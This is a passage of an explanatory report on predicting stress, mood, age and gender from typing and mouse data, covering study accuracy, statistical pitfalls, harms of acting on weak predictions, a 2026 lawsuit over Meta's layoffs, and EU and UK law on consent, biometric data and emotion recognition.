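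Freihaut and Göritz compared a model that received only an identification number for each person with one that also received the mouse measurements. They trained both models on the first 80% of each person's measurements and tested them on the last 20%.

| Mouse data | Rating | R², person only | R², person and mouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | Arousal | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| Ordinary use | Valence | 0.58 | 0.47 |
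| Clicking on circles | Arousal | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| Clicking on circles | Valence | 0.60 | 0.50 |

Adding the mouse data made every prediction worse. For ordinary use, the average error in predicting arousal rose from 11.5 points to 13.5. Without the person-only baseline, an R² of 0.44 would have looked like good evidence that mood can be detected from mouse data.

Freihaut and Göritz attribute the decline to overfitting, meaning the models learned chance patterns in the training data. A model that ignored the mouse data would have matched the baseline, so the lower scores mean that these models got nothing useful from the data, not that the data is misleading. A separate analysis of one mouse measure at a time found many statistically significant links with mood, but each accounted for a tiny share of the variation.

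The study didn't record typing, and it reduced five minutes of ordinary movement to summary measures, which could hide a brief reaction to bad news. Most people also felt fairly good most of the time, with average ratings of about 70 out of 100 for both positive feeling and calmness. The results are therefore stronger evidence about everyday changes in mood than about acute distress.

### General and personal models

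Naegelin, Weibel and colleagues, who ran the simulated office study, also tested their approach on real employees. *One does not fit all* (2025) followed 36 office workers for eight weeks, recording their typing, mouse movements, heart activity and self-reported stress. It compared a general model, trained on other people's data, with personal models, each trained on one person's earlier or later data.

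*One does not fit all* gives a rank correlation of 0.078 between its general model's predictions and the stress that employees reported, testing the model on each employee in turn after training it on the others. Including how the measurements changed over time raised the correlation to 0.096. Personal models based on typing and mouse data averaged 0.188, and choosing among several kinds of model and sets of measurements raised this average to 0.296.

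If the predictions and ratings followed bell curves, these correlations would mean that the general model could pick the more stressful of two moments about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The personal models would be right 56% of the time at a correlation of 0.188 and 60% at 0.296.

The highest figure may be too optimistic. If the researchers chose the best combination for each employee using the same results they reported, some of the improvement would be luck. If an employee gave 100 ratings and the researchers tried five unrelated models that couldn't detect stress, the best of the five would still have a correlation of about 0.12 on average. The sets of measurements may also have included heart data, so keyboard and mouse logs alone might not reach 0.296.

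One argument for training a separate model for each person is that people may react to stress in opposite ways. If one employee speeds up and another slows down, their reactions cancel out in a general model, but separate models can learn both. A personal model also avoids misclassifying habitually slow typing or the effects of an old mouse as stress, as long as the person keeps using the same equipment.

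Freihaut and Göritz found some support for this. For ordinary mouse use, allowing the effect of a measure to vary from person to person significantly improved 58% of their statistical models of arousal and 69% of those of valence. But it increased the share of variation in mood that the models explained by less than one percentage point. Even with earlier data from each person, their predictive model produced no useful predictions.

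Naegelin and colleagues may have done better because they recorded typing as well, or because they trained a separate model for each person instead of one model with identification numbers. The two studies differ in both respects, so we can't tell which mattered.

A personal model could also learn an employee's routine. If someone is usually most stressed on Monday mornings, when they answer email, the model might predict stress from the mouse and keyboard movements typical of answering email. Its predictions would correlate with stress, but a manager could make the same ones from a calendar. To check for this, researchers could add the hour, the day and the application in use to the person-only baseline, then test whether mouse and keyboard data improve its predictions.

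Personal models need stress ratings from each person being monitored, often over several weeks, and few websites could get them. An employer could ask its staff for ratings, but the staff would then know about the monitoring, and European Union law largely bans using AI to infer emotions at work. The ETH Zurich researchers had in mind an app that helps employees notice their own stress. One of them, Jasmine Kerr, said the aim was not to "create a monitoring tool for companies".

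Without emotion or stress ratings, an analyst can still detect that someone is typing differently from usual, but can't tell from the log alone whether the cause is stress, a new keyboard or a sore wrist.

### Why laboratory results shrink

In a laboratory, everyone does the same tasks, while at work the task changes all the time. In Freihaut and colleagues' experiment, the measurements that barely distinguished stressed from unstressed people could be used to tell with 100% accuracy whether someone was clicking on circles or dragging them. In an office log, a small effect of stress is mixed with the much larger effect of switching from email to a spreadsheet.

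Laboratory experiments also create sharper contrasts in how people feel. A job interview is more stressful than most office work, and the researcher knows exactly when it happens. In Freihaut and Göritz's study, a person's ratings typically varied around their own average by about 13 points for valence and 15 for arousal, on 100-point scales. Some of that variation must have come from careless use of the slider, which mouse data could not predict.

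The way researchers analyse and publish results can exaggerate laboratory findings further. Researchers can measure a cursor's path in dozens of ways, and a study that tries enough of them will find some links by chance. Freihaut and colleagues point out that many early projects were small and had no follow-up, which may mean that disappointing results went unpublished. Yamauchi and Xiao ran one of the largest earlier projects, with 897 people across four experiments, and found links with different emotions in different experiments. After people listened to music, mouse movements were related to positive emotions but not negative ones. After people watched film clips, movements were related to attentiveness in women and self-assurance in men.

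Stress is also hard to infer from heart measurements outside the laboratory. Heart rate variability works well in controlled experiments, but Freihaut and Göritz cite a study in which it predicted little of the stress that people reported in everyday life. Part of the difficulty is therefore in measuring everyday stress by any method, and a more detailed mouse or keyboard log wouldn't solve it.

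## How reliable a prediction is for one person and the harm from acting on it

The AUC of 0.65 that Leiva and colleagues measured for gender means that a model would be right about 61% of the time for one person after one session, if men and women were equally common. How much an error matters depends on how the prediction is used. An advertiser can make money from predictions this inaccurate, but if a university used them to look for cheats, most of the students it accused would be honest. Many published scores also make errors look rarer than they are.

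### How scores get inflated

Take the imaginary study in which a researcher split ten volunteers' typing sessions at random between training and testing, and suppose that five of the volunteers are women and five are men. A model that only recognises people picks the right volunteer, and with it the right gender, for 90% of the test sessions. When it picks the wrong volunteer, four of the other nine have the right gender anyway. Its accuracy for gender is

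0.9 + 0.1 × 4/9 = 0.94.

A model that recognised the volunteers only half the time would still score 72%. Both models would be correct for about half of strangers, because a woman who wasn't a volunteer is as likely to type like one of the male volunteers as like one of the female volunteers.

A subject-disjoint test removes this error, but luck can still produce a high score if the test includes only one woman and one man. The same useless model may match all 20 of the woman's sessions to the training volunteer who types most like her, and that volunteer has an even chance of being a woman. The man's match likewise has an even chance of being a man, so the model would get all 40 test sessions right a quarter of the time.

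Trying many models makes lucky results more likely. If a researcher tests 20 useless models on the same 30 people, and their mistakes are unrelated, there is a 64% chance that at least one model gets 20 or more people right. A paper that reports only the best model would then give an accuracy of at least 67%.

Choosing features on the test data can produce even higher scores. If a study has 10 men and 10 women and records 1,000 random yes-or-no features, about 21 features will match gender for at least 15 of the 20 people by luck. Suppose the researcher keeps those features, then holds out one person and predicts their gender by a majority vote of the features. The vote will be right about 99% of the time, because the held-out person's label helped to choose the features. For a new person, it will be right half the time. The researcher can avoid this error by choosing the features again for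 each test, using only the people in the training data.

Unverified labels can also inflate a model's score if their mistakes follow a pattern the model can detect. Suppose a sign-up form starts with 1990 as the year of birth, and people in a hurry, who also move the mouse quickly, leave it there. A model could learn to predict "born in 1990" from quick movements, and the test would count those answers as correct because its labels contain the same mistake.

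### From an AUC to one person

An AUC compares two people, one from each group, but a website usually has one visitor and has to decide which group that visitor belongs to. The conversion is simple if the scores in each group follow bell curves of the same width. Let d′ be the gap between the two group averages, measured in standard deviations. The difference between two randomly chosen scores has an average of d′ and a standard deviation of √2, so

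AUC = Φ(d′/√2), and therefore d′ = √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUC),

where Φ⁻¹ reverses Φ, the share of a standard bell curve below a value. For an AUC of 0.65, Φ⁻¹ is 0.385 and d′ is 0.545. With the cut-off halfway between the two averages, the model is right about

Φ(d′/2) = Φ(0.272) = 61%

of people when the groups are the same size. Leiva and colleagues' own accuracy for gender was a little higher, 65%, but 59% of their workers were men. With that mix, the best cut-off would give about 63%, because leaning towards "man" pays off.

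Predictions are more certain for people whose scores are further from the midpoint. A score *x* standard deviations above the midpoint multiplies the odds of belonging to the higher-scoring group by e^(d′*x*). At one standard deviation above, the chance of belonging to that group is 63%. Only about 5% of people would have scores extreme enough to predict their gender with 75% certainty, and about one in 10,000 would have scores extreme enough for 90% certainty. A company that acted only on near-certain predictions could therefore use them for almost nobody.

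### More sessions from the same person

A company that records the same person in several sessions can average the scores from those sessions. If the errors in ten sessions are independent, averaging divides their standard deviation by √10, which raises d′ from 0.545 to 1.72 and accuracy from 61% to 81%.

But sessions from one person aren't independent. A 60-year-old with quick hands will look young in every session. If scores from the same person correlate at 0.5 within each group, the variance of a ten-session average is (1 + 9 × 0.5)/10 = 0.55 of the variance of one session, instead of the 0.1 for independent sessions. Accuracy then rises only to 64%, and would not pass 65% however many sessions were added. The table gives the same calculation for other AUCs, starting with Leiva and colleagues' results for gender (0.65) and age (0.712).

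| AUC | d′ | One session | Ten independent sessions | Ten sessions correlated at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.55 | 61% | 81% | 64% |
| 0.712 | 0.79 | 65% | 89% | 70% |
| 0.80 | 1.19 | 72% | 97% | 79% |
| 0.90 | 1.81 | 82% | 99.8% | 89% |

The true correlation between sessions depends on what is measured and how long each session lasts. In the invented dwell-time example, two sessions of 25 keystrokes would correlate at 0.9, so further sessions would add almost no information.

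Data from real visitors to Krátky and Chudá's online shop allow a rough check. Their age model had an F-measure of 0.60 from one page. If that is treated as 60% accuracy, a majority vote over ten independent pages would be right about 73% of the time. The actual figure was 67%. For gender, the same calculation gives 60%, which matches their result. The test included 152 people, too few for either comparison to establish how independent the pages were.

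Correlated errors also matter for fairness. A model that is wrong about 36% of people after ten sessions is wrong about many of the same people nearly every time, and these people are unusual for their age or gender.

### When the group is rare

Accuracy measured on two groups of equal size can be very misleading when a company is trying to identify members of a small group. Suppose a test has 90% sensitivity (it flags 90% of the people in the group) and 90% specificity (it clears 90% of everyone else), and the group makes up 5% of users. Out of 1,000 users, 50 belong to the group, and the test flags 45 of them. It also flags 95 of the other 950. Only 45 of the 140 flagged users, or 32%, belong to the group.

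If the scores follow bell curves, a stricter cut-off that flags only 1% of people outside the group would raise the share of correct flags to 76%, but the test would miss about 40% of the group.

Few careful studies of typing and mouse movement come near 90%. With an AUC of 0.65 and the cut-off at the midpoint, a flag would raise the chance that a user belongs to the group from 5% to about 7.5%.

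### Why a weak signal can still pay

Advertisers care about total results across many people, so they can tolerate errors that would be unacceptable in a decision about one person. Suppose an advertisement costs $10 per thousand showings and brings in $18 per thousand when the viewers are women and nothing when they are men. Showing it to equal numbers of women and men brings in $9 per thousand. Showing it only to people a model labels "woman", when 61% of those labels are correct, brings in $10.98. Over ten million showings, this turns a loss of $10,000 into a profit of $9,800, even if the advertiser never learns which labels were wrong.

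Leiva and colleagues chose two broad age groups for their experiment partly because marketing companies care more about fitting customers into segments than about predicting their exact ages.

A person given a wrong label usually just sees an irrelevant advertisement, but the effect on a whole group can be much larger. If an employer showed a job advertisement only to people whom a model labelled "young", and the model was right 65% of the time for both age groups, 65% of younger people would see it but only 35% of older people would. The people who didn't see it would not know they had missed it. Leiva and colleagues cite surveys in which people worried more about advertisements targeted by age, gender or race than about those targeted by interests, and regarded demographic targeting as discriminatory.

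### Combining input telemetry with other data

If two sources of evidence make unrelated errors within each group, an analyst can combine them as

d′ = √(d₁² + d₂²).

Earl and colleagues' typing model predicted gender correctly 60.3% of the time, a d′ of 0.52. Adding a mouse model with a d′ of 0.545 would raise accuracy to about 65%. But if a search engine already predicts gender from people's queries with 80% accuracy, adding the same mouse model would raise that to only 81%.

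The larger change in risk comes from linking the prediction to a name. "Probably over 50" is of little use while it is attached only to a short browser session. Once a company adds it to a customer's file, other people can use it in decisions about credit or employment, even after everyone has forgotten that it was inferred from mouse logs and had a one-in-three chance of being wrong. Each new source that the company adds may also contain a copy of an earlier guess. If a data broker sells an age inferred from purchases, and a second company records it as a date of birth, the two records will seem to confirm each other.

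### Harm from right and wrong predictions

A correct prediction can harm people by disclosing what they chose to keep private. Leiva and colleagues cite two studies that detected neurodegenerative disorders from cursor movements, and few people would want a shop or an employer to learn of such a disorder before they did. A wrong prediction harms people because they are treated as someone they are not. Greater accuracy reduces the harm from wrong predictions but discloses more private information, so accuracy alone can't make a use acceptable.

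Wrong predictions of this kind are also hard to dispute. A customer can correct a wrong date of birth with a passport, but has no document to show that a 70-year-old can type the way they do.

Monitoring can cause harm even without a prediction. Leiva and colleagues point out that people who know they are under surveillance may avoid looking up certain topics. An employee who believes the company infers stress from keyboard logs might act calm all day, whether or not the software works.

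### Age checks in banking

At least one company sells age inference from typing. BioCatch, which supplies fraud detection software to banks, launched a feature called Age Analysis in October 2021 to check credit card applications (BioCatch, 2021). Criminals often apply in an older person's name. At one large card issuer that used the feature, 40% of confirmed fraudulent applications gave an age over 60.

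BioCatch's software estimates an applicant's age from their behavior, compares it with the age on the form, and adjusts the applicant's risk score if the two differ significantly. Finovate reports that BioCatch calls this estimate an "approximate behavioral age". The clues include how long people hold down the mouse button, how they swipe, which way up they hold a phone, and how long they take between pressing a modifier key, such as Shift or Control, and pressing a letter. BioCatch says people become 2 to 3 ms slower at this last task every year after the age of 40.

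At that rate, an average 72-year-old would take 64 to 96 ms longer than an average 40-year-old. The usefulness of that difference depends on how much people of the same age vary, but BioCatch reports neither this variation nor error rates for the feature. It describes one success, an application from a supposed 72-year-old who entered an annual income in the way a much younger person would. The issuer's other fraud tools had not rated the application as high-risk. This single case can't be used to estimate how many honest applicants the same check would delay.

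If fraud is rare, the feature could flag many honest applications. Suppose 1% of applications that give an age over 60 are fraudulent, and the feature flags 90% of those and 10% of the honest ones. Out of 10,000 such applications, it would flag 90 fraudulent and 990 honest ones. The flagged honest applications would come from older people who type fast or who asked a son or daughter to fill in the form.

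BioCatch presents the feature partly as a remedy for that kind of delay. The card issuer had been sending a significant percentage of its over-60 applicants to manual review, and a behavioural age that matched the form could let some of them through sooner. A wrong estimate needn't lead to a refusal, because it only adjusts a risk score. Whether older customers gain or lose overall depends on error rates that only BioCatch and its clients can measure.

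More than 50 financial institutions used BioCatch's software in 2021, but the company didn't say how many of them used Age Analysis. The feature covers only age, and no company appears to have announced a product that infers gender from typing or mouse movement.

### Minimum ages and adults who pose as children

A website with a minimum age of 18 needs accurate predictions for people close to 18, where typing differs least between those under and over the limit. The Korean phone study's age estimates were off by 3.69 years on average. If errors of that size followed a bell curve centred on the true age, the model would put a third of 20-year-olds below 18 and a third of 16-year-olds at 18 or over. The study included only adults, so its errors for teenagers could well be larger.

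The site might require an adult it mistakes for a child to upload an identity document, which reveals more than answering a question about age would. It also lets in any child it mistakes for an adult. Even correct predictions intrude on privacy, because the site has to analyse everyone's typing to find the few visitors who are under age.

Detecting adults who pose as children is harder still, because they are rare and have a reason to disguise their typing. In the experiment by Uzun and colleagues, the best classifier detected 72% of adults who were imitating children, at a setting that misclassified 15.7% of everyone else. If a children's chat service had 10,000 users, 20 of them adults posing as children, the classifier would flag about 14 of those adults and almost 1,570 children. Fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct.

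A moderator could use those flags to decide which conversations to read first. Suspending the accounts automatically would lock out about 110 children for every adult, and children who type well would be the most likely to lose their accounts. The service would also have created a list of accounts that probably belong to real children, which would be dangerous if someone who wanted to harm children obtained it.

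### Exams

In their work on exam fraud, Subash and colleagues reported 80% accuracy in predicting gender. If that figure is accurate and stand-ins take 10 out of 1,000 exams, half of them of the same gender as the real student, a check that compared the predicted gender with the real student's would flag five stand-ins and 198 honest students, so about one accusation in 40 would be justified.

Age would help even less, since a student who pays for a stand-in will probably find one of about the same age. Comparing the movements with those from the student's earlier exams makes more sense, because it tests whether the same person is taking the exam. It can also wrongly flag a student who has a new mouse or an injured hand. With either method, a flag could justify asking for identification but wouldn't be evidence of cheating.

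### Stress programmes

A program that warns employees about their own stress does little damage when it is wrong, as long as nobody else sees the result. An unnecessary suggestion to take a break wastes a few minutes. A missed warning is worse if the employee has come to rely on the program and assumes that no warning means all is well.

The risk changes when the result goes to a manager. Suppose a model separates stressful moments from calm ones with an AUC of 0.65, and 10% of moments are stressful, as in Banholzer and colleagues' study. About 15% of its alerts would be right. A manager who trusted the alerts might take an important project away from someone who was coping well. Even if the alerts were accurate, the manager might take the project away from someone who was under strain and had kept quiet about it to avoid losing the work.

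Averages for whole departments would be less intrusive and more reliable. That protection disappears in a team of three.

### The lawsuit over Meta's layoffs

Employers can also misuse keyboard and mouse records without inferring anything from typing rhythm. Twenty-six anonymous Meta employees sued the company in a federal court in California on 13 July 2026. They were among the roughly 8,000 people, about 10% of the workforce, whom Meta was laying off. They allege that Meta used AI systems to choose whom to dismiss, and that this disadvantaged people who had taken medical, parental or family leave.

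The systems named in the complaint against Meta include an AI assistant called Metamate, agents trained on employees' own messages and documents, records of how much each person used AI, and productivity scores based on keystrokes, mouse activity, screen content, browser history and messages (Sellers, 2026, *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims*). The 26 employees who sued argue that nobody can build up such scores while on leave and that Meta made no allowance for this (Ortutay and Olson, 2026, *26 Meta employees sue, alleging AI-driven layoff picks hit workers*). About half of them had taken leave for pregnancy or to care for someone.

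These allegations concern how much people did on their computers, and the reported claims don't include any inference of age, gender or emotion from keystroke timing or cursor paths. A simple count would show that someone on maternity leave pressed no keys, without measuring how long each key was held down. If the allegations are true, the records were accurate and the harm came from treating absence as poor performance.

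Meta says the claims "lack merit and are not based on facts" and that people, not AI, made the decisions. It had also said that it would use recordings from the Model Capability Initiative only to train models. Linh Doan, a human resources director at Meta, told the court in a declaration that business leaders chose whom to lay off by criteria such as job level, location, skills, length of service and past performance ratings, and that no plaintiff was selected because of leave or disability. These statements leave open how Meta produced the performance ratings. The employees say it did so partly with AI, in which case managers could have made the final decisions while relying on scores that a computer calculated.

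Judge William Orrick refused on 17 July to halt the layoffs. He found that the case raised "serious questions going to the merits", but that arbitration could later compensate the employees for most of what they stood to lose, such as pay and health insurance. Manatt's *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination* notes an exception for four employees on visas that Meta sponsored, who would have up to 60 days to find a new sponsor, change their status or leave the country. Orrick wrote that the harm to them was probably irreparable and ordered Meta to explain how it had selected those four.

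The employees also asked for a preliminary injunction, a longer-lasting order that would keep them in their jobs during arbitration. Their employment agreements require disputes to go to arbitration, with a narrow exception that lets a court temporarily block an irreversible step. Employers and workers typically invoke that exception in disputes over trade secrets or poached clients, not layoffs, according to an analysis published by Euronext. Meta replied on 10 August that the employees could seek everything they wanted in the individual arbitrations they had already begun, according to MLex's *Meta opposes injunction for laid-off employees* (2026).

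On 24 August, Orrick said that the employees were unlikely to get the injunction. Miller (2026) reports in *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration* that the evidence so far hadn't persuaded him that they would probably win. He added that they could use arbitration to pursue their request for an independent audit of the layoff decisions. He did not rule on whether Meta had discriminated against anyone. Arbitration is normally private, so the public may never learn whether keystroke records affected the layoffs, even if an audit establishes this.

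## European and United Kingdom law on consent and inferred attributes

Meta confined its recording programme to staff in the United States. In the European Union (EU), the same logging would have come under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs the use of information about identifiable people, and the ePrivacy Directive, which protects their devices. Any AI system used to draw conclusions from the logs could also have come under the AI Act, which bans some uses of AI and restricts others. The United Kingdom has its own versions of the two privacy laws but no equivalent of the AI Act.

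Two invented cases show how these rules apply together. An online shop records when visitors press and release keys so that it can find faults in its checkout page, and a year later it uses the recordings to predict each visitor's age and gender for advertising. The shop may have had a lawful reason to record, but it would need a new justification for the predictions, most likely fresh consent. An employer records typing to detect intruders and later uses the logs to predict which staff are stressed. It may also have had a lawful reason to record, but the predictions would probably break the AI Act even if its staff agreed to them.

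### Whether the log is personal data

The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The employer's log meets that definition because it is linked to a named account. The shop may not know a visitor's name, but it normally stores the log with a cookie ID or an IP address. In *Breyer* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice held that even an IP address that changes over time is personal data for a website operator if the operator has legal means to identify the visitor through the internet provider.

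The law is less clear if the shop removes the cookie number and sends the log to an analytics firm. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the Court held that coded data can be personal for the organisation that holds the key, but not for a recipient with no reasonable means of identifying anyone. The firm could rely on that ruling, but typing rhythm can itself identify people, so a firm that also held named typing samples from other sites might be able to match them to the log.

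The European Commission wants to add its own version of this test to the GDPR through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Information would not be personal for an organisation that could identify people only illegally or with disproportionate effort, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission proposes revisions to GDPR and other digital rules*. But the Council, which represents the member states' governments, kept the existing definition of personal data in its October 2026 position, White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

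The prediction is also personal data, even when it is wrong. In *Nowak* (2017), the Court held that "personal data" covers opinions and assessments about a person. A visitor could therefore ask the shop for a copy of the label "probably over 50". The GDPR also requires personal data to be accurate, which is a problem for a shop that records a guess with a one-in-three error rate as a fact.

### When typing counts as biometric data

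The GDPR defines biometric data as personal data that results from specific technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics and that allows or confirms their unique identification. Article 9 gives extra protection to "special categories" of data, including biometric data used to identify someone uniquely. A bank that turns keystroke timings into a stored profile to check who is logging in therefore needs explicit consent or another Article 9 exception.

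The shop probably falls outside Article 9, because it wants to infer traits of the person typing without identifying them. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, gave a similar example in its guidelines on video cameras. A shop that detects only customers' gender and age, to choose which advertisement to show, falls outside Article 9 if it doesn't create profiles that could identify them.

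Whether Article 9 applies is harder to decide when one system both identifies people and infers their attributes. Khan and colleagues predicted gender from the output of login models, which exists to tell individuals apart. A bank that did this would be reusing data it had created for identification, and a regulator could reasonably insist that Article 9 still applied.

### Whether the inferred attribute is protected

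Age and gender are not special categories under Article 9, which covers racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, genetic data, biometric data used for identification, health, sex life and sexual orientation.

The ordinary rules can still prevent a company from collecting someone's gender. *Mousse* (2025) concerned a French rail company that made customers choose "Monsieur" or "Madame" when they bought tickets online. The Court held that personalising messages by gender didn't appear essential to a contract for a train journey, and that the risk of discrimination based on gender identity could outweigh the company's interests. A shop that inferred gender without asking would find it even harder to argue that it needed the information.

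The special categories include data about health, including mental health. Whether a stress prediction counts as health data depends partly on how far the Court extends its ruling in case C-184/20 (2022). A Lithuanian anti-corruption law required the head of a publicly funded organisation to declare his private interests, including the name of his spouse or partner, for publication online. The name was not itself special-category data, but readers could deduce his sexual orientation from it. The Court held that publishing information from which people could deduce a protected fact counted as processing special-category data.

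Two later rulings are relevant to predictions that may be wrong. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court held that Article 9 applies regardless of whether the information revealed is correct or the company was trying to obtain it. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), it held that an online order for a medicine sold only in pharmacies is health data, even though the customer may be buying it for someone else.

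An employee could use these rulings to argue that a stress score is health data, despite the weak field evidence for stress detection. The employer could answer that people can infer the protected fact directly from a partner's name or a medicine order, but need a model to infer anything from a list of keystroke times. It could also argue that a stressful afternoon isn't a state of health. That last argument would be much less convincing if the software predicted burnout or depression.

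It is also unsettled whether a raw log is health data merely because someone could use it to detect a disease. If it were, many websites that record mouse movements would need explicit consent. A Commission draft that leaked in November 2025 would have narrowed the definition of health data to information that directly reveals someone's health, but according to Inside Privacy, the published proposal did not change the definition.

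### Permission to read the device

Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive requires consent before anyone stores information on a user's device or accesses information stored there. The main exception is access strictly necessary to provide an online service the user has asked for. The rule covers all information on the device, personal or not.

The EDPB interpreted the rule broadly in guidelines finalised in 2024. In its view, information counts as stored even if it stays in memory only briefly, and a script that makes the browser send information back counts as access. On that reading, the shop needs consent as soon as its script sends key times to the shop's server. A company could argue that a key press is an action by the user, not information stored on the device. The Court of Justice doesn't appear to have ruled on this for keyboard or mouse events.

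The exception for strictly necessary access wouldn't help the shop much, because visitors can buy things without having their typing recorded. A bank that checks typing to stop someone else emptying an account has a better argument, but that argument would be difficult to extend to predicting age for marketing.

The Council wants to expand the list of cases that need no consent. White reports that its position includes access necessary to provide a service, measure an audience or keep the user's device secure. A shop might try to fit ordinary analytics under audience measurement, but predicting one visitor's gender to choose an advertisement goes well beyond counting visitors. These changes are not yet law, and the European Parliament must negotiate with the Council after settling its own position, which it expects to do in February 2027, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026).

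### Whether consent to logging covers a later inference

Consent under the GDPR must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. In *Planet49* (2019), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a pre-ticked box is not valid consent. The person must also be able to withdraw consent as easily as they gave it.

A valid request from the shop might read: "May we record the timing of your key presses and use it to estimate your age and gender, so that we can choose advertisements for you?" The shop would need to ask this separately from its request to record typing for fault-finding, and let visitors refuse and still use the checkout. Consent given through a banner that mentioned only "improving our website" would not cover the prediction, because the banner would not have told visitors about it.

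The shop might try to avoid asking for consent again by relying on the GDPR rule that allows an organisation to use data for a new purpose compatible with the original one. Compatibility depends on factors such as the link between the purposes, what people would expect, the kind of data and the likely consequences. Advertising by inferred gender has little to do with repairing a checkout page, and few visitors would expect it.

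The EDPB goes further in its guidelines on connected cars, where it argues that an organisation can't use the compatibility test at all for data collected with consent under the ePrivacy rule, because the original consent would then mean very little. The organisation would have to ask for consent again or rely on a specific law. A company could dispute this, since the GDPR's wording doesn't expressly exclude such data from the test.

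The Digital Omnibus could give the shop another argument. KIberblick reports that the Council would let organisations process personal data without consent to develop and operate AI systems, on the basis of "legitimate interests". Many AI developers already rely on this basis, but its use for training is legally contested. The shop would still have to show that visitors' interests didn't override its own, and get consent under the ePrivacy rule to collect the key times.

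### Profiling and automated decisions

The GDPR defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates personal aspects of someone, such as their health, behaviour or performance at work. Regulators have said that sorting customers by a known age or sex isn't necessarily profiling. Predicting an age that a customer never gave is much more clearly profiling. Customers have an absolute right to object to profiling for direct marketing, so a shop would have to stop profiling them for that purpose if they objected.

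Stricter rules apply when a computer alone makes a decision that has legal or similarly serious effects. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court held that calculating a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on the result. A bank that refused credit cards mainly because of an age estimate like BioCatch's could face the same argument. Its legal risk would be lower if it used the estimate only to choose which applications staff should read, provided they could really change the outcome.

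### Why regulators doubt employees' consent

Employees depend on their employer for pay and promotion, so they may agree to monitoring because they fear the consequences of refusing. The EDPB therefore considers employees' consent unlikely to be freely given in most cases. It accepts exceptions where refusing has no adverse consequences. A voluntary typing study might qualify if managers never learned who had declined, but compulsory monitoring software on a work laptop would not.

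Most employers therefore have to rely on another legal basis, such as legitimate interests, and show that the monitoring is necessary and proportionate. In a 2017 opinion on data processing at work, the EDPB's predecessor considered software that records home workers' keystrokes and mouse movements disproportionate, and thought an employer very unlikely to justify it by legitimate interests. That opinion isn't binding, and a bank protecting a payment system would have a stronger case than an employer measuring effort. Member states can also make their own rules for employment, so what is allowed may differ between countries.

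### Emotion recognition under the AI Act

The AI Act defines biometric data more broadly than the GDPR does because it leaves out the GDPR's words about unique identification. The definition appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) explain that the definition is meant to cover systems that do more than identify people. But under one of the Act's own recitals, biometric data should be interpreted in the light of the GDPR. Santalu's *What is an Emotion Recognition System under the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act?* discussed ambiguities in the Act's definitions before the bans took effect.

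The EU AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as an AI system for identifying or inferring people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. Article 5 bans supplying or using AI to infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban took effect on 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of turnover. The July 2026 amendments added other bans but left the emotion ban unchanged.

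The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, give the example of a system that infers emotions from the way someone types. An employer may not use such a system because it relies on biometric data, but the ban doesn't cover systems that infer emotions from the wording of a text, which isn't biometric data. This ban therefore wouldn't stop an employer with a full keyboard log from analysing the typed words for signs of anger, though it would stop them from analysing the dwell times. This is odd, because the words may well reveal more than the timing.

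The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and a court could read the ban more widely. The ban's wording covers "AI systems to infer emotions" and doesn't mention biometric data. The Commission added the biometric data limit to make the ban consistent with the rest of the Act.

The law probably treats mouse logs the same way as typing. The Commission's 2025 list of behavioural biometrics includes keystrokes but not mouse movements. Its May 2026 draft adds "click patterns".

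Stress is a less obvious case than anger because the Act excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue, so a supplier might try to sell a stress detector as a fatigue detector. The Commission says that employers may not monitor stress levels generally, and that systems for detecting burnout or depression at work are also prohibited. The Commission would allow an employer to measure anxiety only where stress creates a specific danger, for example among people working with dangerous machines or chemicals, and the employer could not reuse the results to assess performance. The medical exception covers treatment with approved medical devices, not general wellbeing.

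The European Commission defines the workplace to include job applicants, contractors and volunteers. In education, the Commission would allow eye tracking to detect cheating in an online exam, but not if it also detects anxiety. By the same reasoning, an exam provider could compare a student's typing with an earlier sample but could not use it to infer whether the student is nervous.

Some cases remain uncertain, including the stress app for employees' own use that the ETH Zurich researchers had in mind. The Commission accepts emotion recognition for an employee's personal training if human resources staff never see the results and the results can't affect the person's job. But it also lists assessment of employees' wellbeing as prohibited, and the app could fit either description. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* also raises doubts about products that infer emotions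 only as a secondary function, such as a program that transcribes meetings.

Customers have less protection. The Commission says the ban doesn't cover, for example, emotion recognition from customers' keystrokes for personalised marketing. Such a system is "high-risk", so its supplier will have to meet requirements on matters such as data quality, documentation and human oversight. The July amendments postponed the start of these duties from August 2026 to December 2027, according to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

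### Where age and gender predictions fall

A system that predicts age or gender from typing is normally a biometric categorisation system, which the Act defines as AI that assigns people to categories on the basis of their biometric data. The definition excludes systems that are both ancillary to another commercial service and strictly necessary for technical reasons. The shop could hardly use that exclusion, since its checkout works without information about anyone's gender.

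The EU AI Act bans biometric categorisation that infers a person's race, sexual orientation, sex life, trade union membership, or political, religious or philosophical views. The ban does not cover inferring age or gender. The Commission does not consider these inferences high-risk either, because it limits that class to characteristics protected by Article 9 of the GDPR. The law firm Hogan Lovells reads the draft guidelines as confirming this for companies that use keystrokes to assign an age or gender for advertising or age checks.

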